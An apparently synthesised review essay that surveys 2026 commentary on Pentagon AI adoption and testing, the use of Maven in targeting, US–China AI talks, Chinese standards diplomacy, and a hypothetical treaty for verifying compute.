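Elbaum's head start matters only if the military can use it. On this point, the best companion to the June articles is *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), published on War on the Rocks on 18 August. Jordan Kane spent nine years advising Congress and the defence and state departments, and Hamza Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. They argue that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first.

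They welcome much of what Hegseth has done to clear barriers, but say the Pentagon lacks the engineers, compute, usable data and testing capacity for the remaining work. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Elbaum assumes new frontier models will appear every four to six months, so a model could be two to four generations old by the time it was approved. A few months of exclusive access would run out before then.

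Some work has moved faster. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had reached 1.5 million users, about half of the staff it was built for. Both are achievements, but making a model available is much easier than building it into how a headquarters chooses targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations.

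They worry most about targeting. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then, but no independent test shows whether it has. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

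Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which checks whether it does what the seller claims. They would speed up accreditation by granting it provisionally and monitoring the software afterwards. They would keep capability evaluation independent and compulsory, with Congress paying universities and federally funded research centres to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data. They also want workforce, compute, data and evaluation to become a separate pace-setting project, under one leader with a budget.

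Other writers also see the problem as institutional. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks through a case study of autonomous drones. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) calls the American gap "institutional, not technological".

Almost none of Kane and Chaudhry's advice depends on an arms race with China. An army that lets software propose targets needs to know how often the software is wrong, whatever China is doing. Kane and Chaudhry add that testing helps adoption, because commanders avoid systems they do not trust. This is plausible, though a commander under fire may well use an untested system that seems to work. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI. By August the deadlines for all three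 had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

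## Proposals for US–China talks and monitoring, May to November 2026

Hegseth, Lin and Elbaum all call for steps the United States could take without China's agreement. Three other War on the Rocks articles from 2026 deal with diplomacy, and were published while the two governments were restarting official talks on AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026) quotes the statement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the latest of the three articles. The statement does not cover other weapons or other decisions about nuclear weapons.

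Official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review. Trump visited China in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to hold a government dialogue on AI, China Daily reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that month that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy, but 2026 was much better than 2024.

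Shortly before Xi came to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next session due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term Trump dislikes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text beside the Chinese State Council's version, which is nearly the same but keeps the word "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

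Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's rule on overseas data centres took effect. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But Voice of America reported, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

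According to China's own account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries are to keep AI "always under human control". Beijing had used almost the same words in September. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that an "action plan" on strategic stability is to be written. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

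Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding on military decisions would work. Taken literally, it might change very little, because an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is "involved" in the decision even with only seconds to look at each one.

### Wong and Fedasiuk on who writes the rules

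Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), both of the American Enterprise Institute, see Chinese diplomacy on AI mainly as a threat to American business. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published on 21 May, they argue that a country whose rules others copy will find it easier to sell its technology abroad. The AI race they describe is over markets and technical standards, not weapons.

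Under a Chinese standard called TC260-003, developers should sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent (200 items) contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, this keeps out material that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protests on 4 June 1989. Users who download a model and remove its basic filters still get much of the political slant, because it comes from the training data.

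Wong and Fedasiuk describe three ways such rules could spread. In 2025 China filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies and tried to lead work on 285 standards. It has also made regional agreements, including one with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to launch an AI safety network. Wong and Fedasiuk think the third route, digital infrastructure, matters most. Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in such infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that runs on Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese rules simply because it is convenient.

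The evidence that this is already happening is thin. The $22 billion averages about $200 million per country over roughly nine years and includes telecom networks and surveillance cameras. A standards body can reject a proposal, and Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China is aiming for a large number of proposals. They cite joint AI standards announced with Laos and Cambodia, but name no country that has adopted the sampling rule.

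If many countries did adopt it, American companies would have to build a separate model for each market, stay out, or censor their models. Google faced this choice in China, which it entered with a censored search engine in 2006 and left in 2010. Wong and Fedasiuk also point to Apple, which delayed several AI features in Europe because of the EU's Digital Markets Act. That example shows foreign rules can delay American products, though the Act is a competition law that Beijing did not influence.

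They recommend competing inside the standards bodies that the Trump administration has treated as an obstacle, and looking for common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, they say, but do not determine who writes the rules in countries where China is already selling. They admit that Washington would first have to decide what it wants other countries to do with AI, and expect that to be the hard part.

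### Daley's hypothetical pact

In *Proving the Negative*, published on 19 August, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks what it would take for the United States and China to accept a limit. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or military capabilities, usually with verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement. Daley works through an imaginary agreement between the two countries to see where verification would fail.

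The pact would require each country to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, so both countries could keep building better models. Each would get warning of what the other was about to build.

The reporting would rely on national laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow part of these records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for "managed access", a visit on terms that limit what the inspectors see. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, such as closer inspection or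 a loss of market access. They would also need help from other countries, since Chinese companies have rented chips abroad.

Daley thinks both sides might want this if they expected AI development to continue and didn't expect a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would also have to cost more than a country could gain by hiding its work.

The leading country would refuse a pact to declare training runs if it expected its advantage to last. If Washington believed that one more run would put it permanently ahead, declaring the run would weaken that advantage by giving Beijing time to respond. Beijing, which is behind, would welcome the warning.

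The pact's feasibility therefore depends on whether leads in AI last, a question Arbel and Tokson raised. If they are right that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last, both countries have a reason to sign. But leaders act on what they believe, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Daley assumes that the two countries share an interest in warning but does not try to prove it.

### Three inspections or seven

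Even governments that both want a pact can fail to agree on how to check it. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would provide assurance, but they would also give the inspectors a chance to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

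Daley draws three warnings from research on arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that agreements are rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could use in a war. Missile silos are easy to count from a distance, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to go inside the building, where they see everything else in it. A large AI cluster falls somewhere between the two. It is big and uses a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

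The second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even reports that contain nothing except confirmation that all is well could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the reports might reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The inspecting country can also keep the data and analyse it again years later with stronger AI.

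The third comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which what counts as "adequate" depends more on politicians than on instruments. A country can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This is difficult, but opponents of a test ban treated the possibility as proof that no ban could work. Opponents of a limit on computation could do the same with any imaginable way of evading it.

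Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts what the secretariat can see, which leaves doubt about whether the country is complying. Politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better software may catch more cheating, but if it also extracts more secrets from the same records, the inspected country has a reason to hand over fewer records.

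The events of 1963 support only part of this. They show that two governments could not agree on how much doubt to accept, but not that better instruments made agreement harder. Another of Daley's examples suggests the opposite. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI may be different, because software can find patterns in old records that nobody thought sensitive at the time. Until someone tries such a scheme, the cycle is a plausible prediction.

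A fixed threshold would also go out of date quickly. RAND reported that better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months. If that rate continues, a training run just under the threshold two years after signing could match one that would have needed eight times as much computation at signing. Models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to declare. Daley accepts that the threshold would need regular revision, which would reopen the political argument each time.

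Daley's remedies aim to slow the cycle, since he doubts that anything can stop it. He wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, without having to trust them to ignore the rest. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test possible evasions under rules agreed beforehand, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. Detection also has to be fast, because it is too late if a secretariat discovers a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

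Joint technical trials could begin now, unofficially, before either government commits to a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argued in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is hard to control but that early steps would improve the odds of later agreements.

### Lonergan on confidence-building

Writing on 6 November, Erica Lonergan examines the dialogue and the incident channel that the governments had announced. She calls them confidence-building measures, like those Scharre recommended in 2021. She does not count them as arms control because they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. They bind neither side, but they may make the rivals more transparent to each other and keep them in contact.

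Arms control requires each side to give something up, and each then needs to know that the other has done so. A confidence-building measure can be useful while both sides keep everything they have, so Daley's cycle hardly arises, but such a measure does nothing to slow a race.

Lonergan sees the Cold War record as some guide to the prospects, although the geopolitics and the technology both differ. In 1963, Washington and Moscow could not agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven, but they did agree to set up a hotline. Lawfare suggests that hotline as a model for AI, along with a 1971 agreement in which each superpower promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

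The comparison is weaker in two ways. Everyone involved knew what a nuclear accident was, but an "AI incident" could be a stolen model, a runaway cyberattack or a drone that fires on the wrong ship. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, whereas a private company will often be the first to learn that its model has done something dangerous, and it may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one. Carnegie advised Washington to work closely with the developers while bearing their commercial interests in mind.

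Lonergan considers what the talks should take up first and finds the strongest shared concern in AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. China said in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". The 2024 statement does not address much of this danger, because a human can keep control of the launch decision and still act on bad information. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, written for CSIS in 2022, Gregory Allen imagined a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reporting an American attack, leading China's leaders to order what they believe is a counterattack.

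Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would begin talks with misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, especially in cyberattacks and biology. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. The Tsinghua proposal is easier to start with, since neither side has to discuss its own forces, but it would do less about the accident that Allen describes.

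### An incident dialogue

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a more permanent structure in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents together afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry.

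| Arrangement | What each country would do | Limit on AI development | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 announcement | Exchange views and keep a channel open for incidents | None | None |
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Agree on definitions, share information, notify, review incidents jointly | None | Joint review after an incident |
| Daley's hypothetical pact | Declare large training runs in advance | No undeclared runs above a threshold | Company records, chip inventories, managed access |

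Definitions should come first, because a hotline is of little use if one side thinks an event is worth reporting and the other does not. Progress may be slow. Brookings (2025) describes an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that held 11 rounds in just over five years. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary together.

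### Would Beijing cheat, and would its military talk?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI agreements because it intends to break them. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. They would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools.

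The point about phishing is right, but it is an objection to rules on how people use AI, whereas Daley's pact would monitor large training runs, which need buildings, power and thousands of chips. Dodge and Hochberg want to exploit a few countries' control over the supply of those chips, and that control would also help an inspector count them. Their evidence of smuggling does weaken Daley's pact, because a secretariat cannot compare records with an inventory that leaves out smuggled chips, and it weakens their own policy for the same reason.

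Others reply that the two countries do not need to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and the Center for American Progress says that talks need mutual self-interest rather than trust. This answers the objection only to the extent that the checks work. Cheating matters less for an incident channel, because it sets no limit to break. A country could still stay silent or send a false report, but silence would leave the other no worse informed than it is now.

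The objection about China's military is harder to answer. Allen was a director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the department twice asked to discuss AI risks with its Chinese counterparts. He reported in his CSIS article that the Chinese side refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. He added that public promises from Chinese diplomats count for little here because the army belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry cannot speak for it with authority.

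That evidence is at least four years old, and Xi, who leads both the party and the state, has since endorsed human control of nuclear decisions. But a treasury secretary and a vice premier prepared the September announcement, and neither has a military command. Allen thought nothing could replace direct talks between the two militaries.

Godek and Elmgren would use channels that the US and Chinese militaries already have, including the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and a telephone link. Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss encounters at sea. They take it as proof that Washington and Beijing can keep a narrow dialogue going when meetings are regular and both see some benefit. But Beijing cancelled both the maritime meetings and the policy talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the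 two militaries did not resume them until 2024.
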